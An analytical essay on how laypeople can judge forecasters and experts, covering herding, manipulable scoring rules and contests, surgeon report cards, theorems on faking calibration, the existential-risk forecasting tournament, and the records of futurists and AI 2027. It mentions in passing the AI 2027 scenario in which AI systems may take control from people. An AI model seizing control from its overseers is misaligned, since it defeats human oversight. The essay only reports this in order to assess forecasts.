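Now suppose Carla speaks first and Dev's evidence points the other way. Dev has no reason to think himself more competent than Carla, so each of them is equally likely to be right. His reputation will average about 56% if he agrees with her and 33% if he follows his own evidence, so he copies her. Once observers realise that he always does this, they learn nothing from his agreement and his reputation stays at 50%, which is still better than 33%.

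The example assumes that competent people make the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, Dev would gain nothing by copying. When they do make the same mistakes, advisers can keep respectable reputations while suppressing what they know, and a layperson who thinks they have heard two independent opinions has heard only one.

There is some evidence of this among stock analysts. Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon reported in 2000 that inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus than experienced ones and were more likely to lose their jobs after bold forecasts, even when they were equally accurate.

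### Rare hits and hidden losses

People with less to lose may prefer the opposite strategy. Suppose a market crashes in one year out of ten and nobody can tell which. An alarmist who gives a crash a 90% chance every year can expect a Brier score of 0.73, while a sober forecaster who always says 10% can expect 0.09. But after a crash, only the alarmist can claim to have seen it coming. Over ten years, the alarmist has about a 65% chance of at least one such success.

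Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They studied a *Wall Street Journal* survey in which about 50 economists forecast interest rates, inflation and other figures every six months. They called an outcome extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average forecast. Economists who correctly predicted more of these outcomes were less accurate overall, and the one who correctly predicted the most had the worst overall record.

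A careful forecaster moves far from the average only when the evidence is strong, which is rare. People who overreact to weak evidence make many more extreme forecasts, so they account for most of the extreme forecasts that turn out to be right. Extreme successes do not count against everyone, though. Someone who has made three extreme forecasts in a career and got two right may know something. We can tell the difference by looking at a forecaster's failed forecasts as well.

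Investors can also create the reverse pattern, in which successes are frequent and the rare failure is enormous. Foster and Vohra (2011) note in *Calibration* that fund managers can use derivatives to look good for long periods while hiding the risk of a huge loss. For example, a manager could stake the whole fund every year on a bet with a 90% chance of winning, where a win adds 11% and a loss wipes out the fund. The bet makes no money on average, but the manager has a 59% chance of showing five consecutive years of 11% gains. Selling insurance against a market crash works similarly.

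An investor who sees only the yearly returns can't distinguish this manager from a skilled one until the loss arrives. The usual performance measures make the problem harder to spot because they assume that returns roughly follow a bell curve. Financial economists have designed alternatives that work like proper scoring rules, so an uninformed manager can't improve the expected score by departing from a standard portfolio.

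### The last matches of a contest

Contest prizes encourage forecasters to take risks if they are behind and to avoid them if they are ahead. MacKay was leading the 2010 World Cup forecasting contest with a few matches left and, to protect the lead, submitted more cautious probabilities than the ones calculated for those matches. These turned out to be almost the same as the bookmakers' odds, which the runner-up had been copying throughout. Because the two contestants' forecasts were now nearly the same, the remaining results could hardly change the gap between them.

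A contestant in second place can improve their chance of winning by exaggerating. Suppose one yes-or-no question is left, the leader is ahead by 0.1 points in total Brier score (lower is better), and both contestants think the event has a 55% chance. If both say 55%, they score the same on this question and the leader wins. If the runner-up says 100% instead and the event happens, the leader scores 0.2025 and the runner-up scores 0, so the runner-up overtakes the leader. Exaggerating raises the runner-up's chance of winning from zero to 55%, but worsens their expected score on the question from 0.2475 to 0.45.

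A Brier score is a proper scoring rule, but a prize for first place is not, because it rewards rank regardless of the winning margin. MacKay recommends that contestants submit all their forecasts in advance, so that nobody can gamble late in response to the standings. A contestant who cares only about first place may still exaggerate from the start. Aldous's simulations showed that forecasters close to the true probabilities can struggle to win a large contest even when everyone is honest.

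A flawed scoring rule can reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs. Sempere and Lawsen prove that the rule used in 2021 by Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, was not proper, meaning that forecasters could sometimes improve their expected score by stating a much higher probability than they believed. Good Judgment recruited new superforecasters from the top 2% of forecasters on that site, so some may have qualified partly by understanding the rule.

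### Surgeons and sick patients

Surgeons can improve their records by choosing whom to operate on. Suppose 80 of a surgeon's 100 patients have a 2% risk of dying and the other 20 have a 15% risk. The surgeon should expect 4.6 deaths. Turning away those 20 lowers the expected death rate from 4.6% to 2%, with no change in skill.

Public report cards usually adjust for this by comparing actual deaths with the number expected for similar patients. But surgeons can see signs of illness that the statistics leave out. If the adjustment puts the sickest patients' risk of death at 10% when it is really 15%, the expected number of deaths among the 100 will be 3.6. A surgeon who treats everyone will then appear 28% worse than expected, while one who turns the sickest away will look average.

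New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for coronary bypass surgery in the early 1990s. David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite studied the effects in *Is More Information Better?* (2003). They used records of elderly Medicare patients from 1987 to 1994 to compare changes in the two states with changes elsewhere. They also looked at everyone admitted with a heart attack, because surgeons' choices about whom to operate on don't affect who is in that group.

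After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in the two states were healthier before surgery than expected from the trend elsewhere. Surgeons did more operations, but the extra ones were on healthier patients. Among heart attack patients, costs rose and the sickest had worse results, including more heart failure. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in their first years.

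Other researchers had reached a more favourable conclusion about New York. In 1998 Eric Peterson and colleagues reported that deaths within 30 days of bypass surgery had fallen by 33% among the state's Medicare patients between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally. Elderly heart attack patients had become more likely to get a bypass, and leaving the state for surgery had not become more common. But when Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein surveyed surgeons in Pennsylvania, 63% said they had become less willing to operate on the most severely ill.

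These findings are partly compatible. Bypass surgery can become more common overall while becoming harder for the sickest patients to get, and a lower death rate among people who had surgery could come from better surgery, healthier patients or both. Following all heart attack patients is the better way to detect selection. But Dranove and colleagues measured illness partly by earlier hospital spending, a rough guide, and their data end soon after the report cards began. Their study shows a serious early problem, but it doesn't establish that published records always have this effect.

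### Calibration without knowledge

All these methods exploit a flaw in the record, such as missing predictions or a badly designed prize. Several theorems show that some tests can fail even when the record is complete and everyone answers the same questions.

Calibration is the best-known example. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, describes a study of about a million questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. Events with a forecast of p% happened about p% of the time, and Tabarrok comments, "Can't beat that." In fact it is possible to do better. The forecaster who said "30%" every morning was calibrated too, just by stating the base rate, the overall frequency of rain. Now suppose it rains every second day. The following forecasts are adapted from Foster and Vohra:

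| Forecast | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% every day | Yes | 0.25 |
| 0% before dry days, 100% before wet ones | Yes | 0 |
| 10% before dry days, 90% before wet ones | No | 0.01 |

The third forecaster is not calibrated but is far more useful than the first. The study of prediction markets also measured accuracy, so this example counts only against treating calibration as enough.

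A forecaster at least has to know the base rate to state it. But in 1998 Foster and Vohra proved that someone who knows nothing about the weather can become calibrated, whatever the weather does, by choosing forecasts partly at random.

The forecaster's rule must include some randomness. If the rule is fixed, an opponent who knows it and controls the weather can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so that low forecasts are always too low and high ones too high. The opponent can't do this without knowing which forecast is coming.

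A method Foster published in 1999 illustrates how to choose a forecast. The forecaster uses steps of 10 percentage points and tracks how often it has rained after each forecast. Suppose it has rained on 64% of the days with a 60% forecast and on 66% of the days with a 70% forecast. The lower forecast has been too low and the higher one too high, so the forecaster picks one of the two at random. If it then rains, the record of the 60% forecasts gets worse if the forecaster picked 60%, and the record of the 70% forecasts improves if the forecaster picked 70%. A dry day does the opposite. If the forecaster picks between the two with suitable odds, the errors balance on average and shrink relative to the length of the record.

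The forecaster can always find such a pair unless one forecast is already exactly right. The errors must change direction somewhere between a forecast of 0%, which can never be too high, and one of 100%, which can never be too low. Using finer steps between the allowed forecasts brings the forecaster closer to perfect calibration.

A tester could also look for patterns in the weather. Suppose two wet days always alternate with two dry ones. A constant forecast of 50% is then calibrated overall, and even on odd and even days separately, but the tester can expose the forecaster by checking the days that follow two dry ones, when it always rains. However, Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra showed in 2003 that an ignorant forecaster can eventually pass every check of this kind that a computer program could carry out.

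### Passing any finite test

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the result beyond calibration to any test that passes or fails a forecaster based on a fixed number of forecasts and outcomes. Suppose that someone who knows the true probabilities has at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. Sandroni proved that an ignorant forecaster then also has a way to get at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever the outcomes are.

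Suppose a one-day test of rain forecasts must give an expert who knows the true chance of rain at least a 95% chance of passing. If the true chance of rain is 50%, the expert will forecast 50%, so the test must pass that forecast whether or not it rains. Someone who knows nothing about the weather can therefore pass by forecasting 50%.

For longer tests, the proof uses an imaginary game between the forecaster and a player that game theorists call Nature. Nature chooses the process that produces the weather, and the forecaster wins by passing the test.

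1. Suppose Nature has to choose first and announce its plan. It may choose at random, for example by tossing a coin between a climate where it rains on 20% of days and one where it rains on 60%.
2. A random choice between processes is itself a process. In this example the chance of rain on the first day is 40%, and the forecaster can calculate each later chance from the weather so far. A forecaster who knows the plan therefore knows the true probabilities, and passes at least 95% of the time.
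3. The minimax theorem says that, in games of this type, a player who may randomise does as well by choosing first as by choosing second. The forecaster must therefore have a randomised method that passes at least 95% of the time against everything Nature could do.

Although the forecaster needs to know the test, keeping it secret does not help much. A secret test is like a random choice among known tests, and if an expert would pass each of them, the argument also applies to the random choice. A fine for failing does not deter impostors either. If someone offers $10 for forecasts and charges $100 for failing a test that an ignorant person can pass 99% of the time, the ignorant person still expects to earn at least $9. Pomatto (2021) describes such a person as wanting to establish a false reputation for competence.

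Scoring rules alone do not avoid the problem the theorem describes. A Brier score of 0.2 is excellent if the events were close to coin tosses and poor if their outcomes were nearly certain, and a tester who doesn't know the true probabilities cannot tell which was the case.

### Ways around the theorem

Sandroni's theorem assumes that the tester will accept any possible process. But *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart 2009) shows that a tester who already has beliefs about the world can usually distinguish informed from uninformed forecasters by checking whether their forecasts explain the outcomes better than the tester's own. The test rejects some true experts, but only where the tester would soon have learned the true probabilities anyway.

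Instead of only daily forecasts, a tester can ask for a complete theory at the start, including what the forecaster would predict after events that never happen. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, construct a test of such theories that true experts pass and that no random choice of theories can be sure of passing. The test must use these hypothetical forecasts, because Shmaya proved that an ignorant forecaster can manipulate essentially any test that uses only the actual forecasts and outcomes, even with an endless record. But catching an impostor can take extremely long, so the result mainly shows what is possible in principle.

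The minimax theorem proves that an impostor has a winning method, but not that anyone could carry it out. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, Fortnow and Vohra (2009) devised a quick test that treats the outcomes as a large number followed by its factors. When the factors are correct, the test fails any forecaster who did not give them a high probability. An ignorant forecaster who could pass this test could also factorise large numbers, and nobody knows an efficient method for doing that on an ordinary computer.

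Their example is artificial, since real weather does not encode factorisations. It shows that some simple tests are too hard to cheat, but it does not show this for the tests in common use. Ordinary calibration remains easy to fake, because Foster's method requires little more than a tally and a source of random numbers.

Comparing two forecasters changes the problem more fundamentally. In *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, Feinberg and Stewart (2008) imagine that one expert puts the chance of a rise in unemployment at 40% whenever another puts it at 30%. Unemployment cannot rise in both 40% and 30% of those periods, so if they keep disagreeing, at least one must fail. Their test checks each expert's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts. A true expert is certain to pass in the long run. An ignorant rival will fail under all but a small set of the processes that could generate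 the outcomes, because passing requires staying close to the expert's forecasts.

Sandroni's proof fails here because the ignorant forecaster can no longer treat a random choice between climates as a single process. If the chosen climate is the one where it rains on 60% of days, the expert says 60% from the first day. An ignorant forecaster who starts at 40% will do worse until the weather shows which climate it is.

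*Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) offers a simpler test along these lines. It compares the probabilities that the two forecasters assigned to the events that occurred, and needs only a fixed number of periods for any chosen degree of reliability. If it doesn't identify the informed expert, the other person's forecasts were close to the expert's, so someone who needed forecasts would have lost little by choosing the wrong person.

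The fixed number of periods can still be large. To tell a true 40% from a true 30% with an error of about two standard deviations, a tester would need 340 to 380 periods in which the two experts disagreed in this way, or about thirty years of monthly unemployment figures.

These comparisons also work best when one of the rivals is an expert. Olszewski and Sandroni showed in another paper that if nobody knows the true probabilities, several forecasters can each pass a test meant to identify someone who does. Feinberg and Stewart have a stricter version of their test that two impostors will almost never both pass, but it also fails some true experts.

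## Does a record on old questions count on a new one?

Any test of a forecaster must use questions whose answers eventually become known, but a layperson usually needs help with a different question. They reason that an adviser who was right about the old questions will probably be right about the new one. This inference can fail if the new question is about another subject, if its answer lies much further in the future, or if conditions have changed since the adviser earned the record.

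Shrinkage can allow for the difference between old and new questions. Let w be the weight a record deserves when the new questions resemble the old ones. If skill varies by the same amount among forecasters on both kinds of question, and skill on one kind has a correlation of r with skill on the other, the best weight is r × w. The earlier forecaster scored 0.18 on 400 questions, in a group that averaged 0.20. Because w was 0.8, the expected score on similar questions was 0.184. If r is 0.5, the weight falls to 0.4 and the expected score on the new kind of question is 0.192.

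A longer record cannot make up for a low correlation, because r × w never exceeds r. Measuring r requires scoring the same people on both the old and new kinds of question, which is impossible while the answers to the new ones are decades away.

### From one subject to another

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists infer general intelligence from this. In *The General Factor Of Correctness*, a Slate Star Codex post, Scott Alexander asks whether being right works the same way. If it does, people who turn out to be right about the minimum wage should also be right more often about quantum mechanics or artificial sweeteners.

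His main example comes from archaeology. Researchers long believed that the Clovis people were the first to settle the Americas, but later evidence pointed to earlier settlers. If there is a general factor of correctness, an economist who accepted that there were earlier settlers while the idea was unpopular deserves slightly more trust about economics.

To find such people, Alexander suggests scoring people only where they disagree with the expert consensus. Someone who always agrees with the experts will be right about most things, but a layperson could simply ask the experts. Even with this scoring, the factor might just be intelligence or education. Or it might only separate believers in Bigfoot and astrology from everyone else, which would help a layperson avoid cranks but not choose between two sensible advisers.

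Alexander looked for evidence in a survey of readers of the website LessWrong. Better-calibrated readers were slightly more likely to believe in global warming (a correlation of 0.13) and to support immigration (0.06). Even the larger correlation accounts for less than 2% of the differences between people. Believing in global warming also means agreeing with the experts, so it would not count under Alexander's own rule. Support for immigration can't be scored because it has no correct answer.

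Critics of the idea point to Isaac Newton, who studied alchemy and Biblical prophecy, and to the chemist Linus Pauling, who thought huge doses of vitamin C could solve most health problems. Alexander suspects people remember these cases because they are surprising. Foolish beliefs could still be more common among people with less ability.

A correct answer can also come from poor reasoning. One reader of Alexander's post gave the example of Antarctica. Aristotle proposed a southern continent on thin grounds. The explorer Matthew Flinders dismissed the idea in 1814, after ships had sailed further and further south without finding one, so he had better reasons than Aristotle even though he was wrong. Another reader replied that true beliefs are still more likely than false ones to rest on evidence. That is a fair point about many unrelated beliefs, but someone who has been right about one archaeological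 dispute may just have had the right teacher.

Alexander found the Good Judgment Project more promising, because its superforecasters did well without special knowledge of international relations. But they had shown their skill only on international affairs, and he wanted to see them forecast sports, industry trends and global temperatures. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) adds that tournament questions are necessarily narrow, because experts write them so that the answers will be measurable and unambiguous. A minister facing a new threat has to work out which questions to ask, and a tournament does not test that.

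### From three years to the end of the century

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested superforecasters on questions outside their usual subject and much further into the future. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 people. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and related subjects. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether people who were accurate on short-term questions tended to hold particular views about the distant future.

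*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a tournament in which participants answered 59 questions, many of them about risks to humanity's survival. They first forecast alone, then joined separate online groups for superforecasters and experts. Later the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated the questions and forecast again. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the process had four stages and rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

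Months of debate did little to narrow the disagreement between experts and superforecasters about AI. In the institute's tournament, the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a later project, the institute chose 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

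A layperson might expect superforecasters to be right because of their records, or experts to be right because of their knowledge. By mid-2025 the institute could compare the two groups' accuracy on 38 short-term questions, out of 172 counting separate parts of the original questions. It published the results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarised them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

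Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate of these groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored much worse, 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. This suggests that the superforecasters' skill carried over to new subjects quite well, although the public may also have put in less effort.

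Individual forecasters in both groups could not beat a rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probability each gave to what AI systems actually achieved.

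| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved, so together they may provide little more evidence than one result.

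Climate experts had some of the same reasons as AI experts to expect more progress in their own field. But superforecasters and climate experts both overestimated progress in green technology, and the experts did so by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

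The correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A modest link could still exist, because with 169 people a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be significant. If half the variation in their accuracy scores was luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would show up as only about 0.14. But a layperson who wanted to choose between the worried and the unworried by their records would have found that neither side's was clearly better.

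The experts' better forecasts of AI progress don't settle the matter either. Someone can expect AI to improve quickly and still think people will keep it under control. An estimate of extinction risk depends on both judgements, and the resolved questions tested only the speed of progress.

The institute expects the next set of questions to resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The answers will show whether people who are accurate over three years are also accurate over eight, though seventy years of the century will remain.

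### Predictions from the last century

Old predictions are the only ones that anyone can check over several decades. Two reviews in 2022 reached different verdicts on them.

Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, wanted forecasters who were not famous for having been right. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, known as the "Big Three" of science fiction, and left out their fiction. Arb Research, a consultancy, searched 475 files covering about a third of their nonfiction and scored the predictions about technology it found. These are the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead:

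| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Correct, leaving out ambiguous ones | Same, for difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use phone screens to study documents. He also wrongly expected ground vehicles to hover a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky calls Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad. He argues that because these writers were mostly guessing, people who study a question carefully should do better.

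The percentages depend on several choices. If ambiguous predictions counted as failures, Asimov would drop to 35% and Clarke to 40%. Oddly, both did better on difficult predictions than on the rest. The scorers already knew what had happened when they rated difficulty, and their top grade was "prescient", which implies that the prediction came true. Readers of Karnofsky's post on LessWrong also disputed some of the scores.

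Luu (2022), in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that every one he could judge had a poor record. He put the accuracy of the inventor Ray Kurzweil at 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon at 10%. They tended to apply one big idea, such as accelerating progress in computing, to subjects they knew little about. They rarely examined their past mistakes and used a few successes to promote their next predictions.

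The two reviews differ partly because they cover different people and partly because they judge success differently. Scoring makes a large difference in Kurzweil's case. Admirers credit him with 86% accuracy, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as essentially correct. Luu got 7% when he checked the Wikipedia list that one of these admirers had cited. Karnofsky describes two other reviews of predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. About as many of the predictions for 2009 were true as false, but almost three times as many of those for 2019 were false as true. These reviews at least compare predictions the same person made in the same year, and they suggest that his accuracy fell sharply as the horizon grew from ten years to twenty.

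Karnofsky and Luu also asked different questions. Karnofsky asked whether thoughtful people can make interesting long-range predictions that have a reasonable chance of coming true, and he considers a rate of 40% to 50% good enough to take such predictions seriously. He treats overconfidence as a separate fault. Luu was looking for methods reliable enough to guide decisions about the future, so he counts a confident but failed prediction heavily against the method that produced it.

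Luu concluded that deep knowledge of a subject and learning from mistakes make predictions better. But he found no good forecasters on Wikipedia's list, so he took his successful examples from memory, including the early leaders of Microsoft. He acknowledges that this could bias the comparison. Many people with deep knowledge may have made bad predictions that he had no reason to remember. One of his examples, Bryan Caplan, got every prediction right, but mainly by betting against other people's rash claims, which takes a different skill from foreseeing what will happen.

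Neither review shows how often a well-informed person at the time would have been right about the same things. In *On Futurism*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson imagines people building a better record by making twenty-year forecasts throughout their lives. We could then listen to eighty-year-olds who had done well three times in a row. He would bet that we would mostly ignore them, and that people would call them lucky and out of touch if they disagreed with current fashion.

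### Yudkowsky's early predictions

A forecaster can also earn a good record while little is changing. The rule that predicted no change did well in the tournament partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends. That rule cannot predict when a trend will break, and people who worry about AI mostly expect a break. Some readers have therefore looked at how well particular people foresaw earlier changes in AI.

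Eliezer Yudkowsky did more than almost anyone to develop and spread the idea that AI could destroy humanity. By 2022 he was writing that it was virtually certain to do so. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, argues that readers should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who has thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel's examples include the following:

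- In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and expected it to lead to human extinction by default.
- In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In 2008, in a debate with Hanson, he described a small team making an AI in a basement with modest computing power. The AI would then rapidly improve itself. Hanson put more weight on computing power and data, which later proved central to AI progress.
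- In the early 2010s he treated arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive, although Garfinkel thinks they had important gaps.

Garfinkel also criticises Yudkowsky's later use of a theorem about rational choice, and complains that Yudkowsky has not publicly taken these mistakes into account.

Garfinkel counts only the predictions from 1999 and 2001 as having clearly failed. Yudkowsky was in his early twenties or younger when he made them, and both came from a belief that technology was about to transform the world, so they are closer to one mistake than two. To count the other examples against Yudkowsky, a reader has to agree with Garfinkel's criticism of his arguments, which takes the kind of judgement that a track record was supposed to replace.

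Garfinkel described his examples as "cherry-picked". Someone who has published for over twenty years will have made some bad predictions, so finding a few is weak evidence about the rest. He later explained that he had read Yudkowsky's old writings and come to think that a dramatic, overconfident belief had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. If those beliefs were the most important ones at each stage, they would be a fairer sample, because importance does not depend on how a prediction turned out. But Garfinkel realised that he could not defend that claim. He also conceded that his post had not properly weighed Yudkowsky's mistakes against his contributions, although he still thought the mistakes showed a bias towards dramatic predictions.

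Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that many people have cleaner records only because they never made a bold claim. He also warned that scoring people on their records favours those who mostly repeat what others think, so laypeople would end up deferring to people who are themselves deferring. Ngo thought Yudkowsky's record showed that Yudkowsky was unusually good at finding ideas worth taking seriously, even if his probabilities were too extreme. Garfinkel answered that thinking originally is different from giving reliable probabilities, and that the community already took AI risk seriously and now needed to know how large the risk was.

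Ngo's best evidence was that the effective altruism community had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because many members had learned the arguments from Yudkowsky or people he had influenced.

Ngo proposed correcting for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then giving his view substantial weight. He imagined an organisation whose value depends on a few claims that Yudkowsky thinks are 90% likely and Ngo thinks are 10% likely. Halving Yudkowsky's figure and giving it 30% of the weight yields

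0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205.

The organisation then looks about twice as valuable as it would using Ngo's figure alone, a difference he considers small compared with the other uncertainties in choosing what to fund.

Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, objected that the probabilities can matter much more. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, work to prevent extinction from a pandemic can make a difference in only one future in 10,000. If the chance is below 50%, that work can make a difference in more than half of futures. Ngo responded that Shah was borrowing Yudkowsky's opinion on one question without considering what Yudkowsky thought about related ones, such as whether spending more money on AI safety would help.

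Shah's example also shows how large a change Ngo's correction has to make. Halving 99.99% raises the chance of survival from 0.01% to about 50%, a 5,000-fold increase. A few old mistakes can suggest that Yudkowsky's figure is too high, but a layperson can't tell from them whether to halve it or cut it to a tenth.

### The essay about 2026

Someone who trusts track records could also find one that supports the worried side. In August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story about AI's development. In April 2025 he and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research, become far more capable than people and may take control from them. Alexander, who helped write the scenario, praised the 2021 essay in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten: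 "He got it all right." Alexander then listed exceptions, such as the date of American restrictions on chip exports to China.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) gives a fuller count. Its writer picked out 35 predictions and spent about an hour scoring them:

| Year predicted | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
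| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

This is impressive, given that Kokotajlo did not expect every detail of the story to come true. The share that was completely right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as you would expect when each year of the story builds on the one before.

The 35 predictions provide much less evidence than 35 independent ones would, because many depended on language models continuing to improve as companies made them larger, and on people paying to use them. If luck on any two predictions had a correlation of 0.3, all 35 would carry as much information as about three independent ones. The number 35 is also partly the scorer's choice. Some entries were as vague as "the hype is building", and an AI model that searched the same text found two valid predictions that the scorer had missed. Many other people may also have written forecasts in 2021 that nobody now remembers.

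Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the essay with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo had foreseen that chatbots would come first, then models that write notes to themselves before answering, and then agents that work together on longer tasks. He thinks getting the years right was partly luck. He overestimated how quickly companies would build chip factories and how much AI propaganda would divide the internet. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would use chatbots, but now counts billions.

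Collier asked how much this should make her trust *AI 2027*. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," Kokotajlo replied. He pointed out that *AI 2027* looks fewer years ahead than the essay did, which makes the forecast easier, but that it covers more changes in the technology, which makes it harder. These changes include AI systems that keep learning while they work, entirely new designs, and an "intelligence explosion" in which AI speeds up its own development.

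The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, has twice graded the parts of *AI 2027* that can now be checked. Its February 2026 report, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The best score on a programming test reached 74.5% by mid-2025, compared with 85% in the scenario, while OpenAI's annual revenue was $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion.

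The estimate is based on 15 predictions, seven of them about computing power. The project averaged them by category so that those seven would not dominate. Averaging the individual predictions instead would have given a pace of 75%. Forecasters in a separate survey had also overestimated progress on the programming test, and they underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half. *AI 2027* did better on revenue, but on the programming test it did only modestly better than other informed people, if at all.

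In August the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. It had dropped some older predictions from the count, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025, so progress did not necessarily speed up by that much. The project judged the scenario's account of early 2026, which centres on automated coding, very accurate, but called the account of mid-2026 "more of a miss". The Chinese government had not brought the country's AI projects together as predicted, and leading American companies had not secured themselves against attack as well as the scenario predicted.

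The project uses these estimates to adjust its forecasts. At 75% of the scenario's pace, AI would be able to replace a leading company's human programmers in mid-2027. The adjustment assumes that the scenario, which has been roughly right about the growth of AI so far, will also be right about what happens once AI does most of the research, but none of the graded predictions tests that.

Kokotajlo's record is good evidence against anyone who said in 2021 that language models would soon stop improving. It is much less useful for choosing between people who both expected progress to continue. The forecasting company FutureSearch studied the *AI 2027* team's models before publication and predicted that superhuman coders would arrive later than the team expected, because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. A year later, one of FutureSearch's forecasters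 found many of the scenario's specific predictions "scarily close" to reality. Both teams had expected AI to keep improving in 2025, so that improvement did little to show which team was right about later years.

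## How can competence be judged when outcomes are few or late?

It may take years to learn whether FutureSearch or *AI 2027* made the better forecast, and a surgeon may retire before anyone has seen enough operations to judge their skill. Laypeople who need advice sooner must use other evidence. An organiser can set the experts test questions or compare their forecasts with other people's. A layperson can also look at how experts work, question them, or rely on a group instead of one person. Each method replaces the result that matters with something easier to observe, and the layperson has to trust that the two are correlated.

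### Test questions with known answers

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method called the classical model in the late 1980s. Officials used it during the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat, and scientists have used it to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. An organiser asks a panel of experts the questions that matter, along with about ten test questions from the same field. The organiser knows the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts do not.

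For each question, an expert gives three numbers. The true value should have a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. These numbers divide the scale into four parts, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values.

The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would fit these percentages at least as badly by chance. To find it for N test questions, the organiser calculates

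2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ),

where sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in part i and pᵢ is the share that should have. A standard statistical table (for the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom) converts the result into a probability.

An expert could avoid misses by giving very wide ranges, so the method also has an information score, which is higher for narrow ranges:

Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ).

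Here rᵢ is the fraction of the whole scale that part i covers. An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score, except that experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

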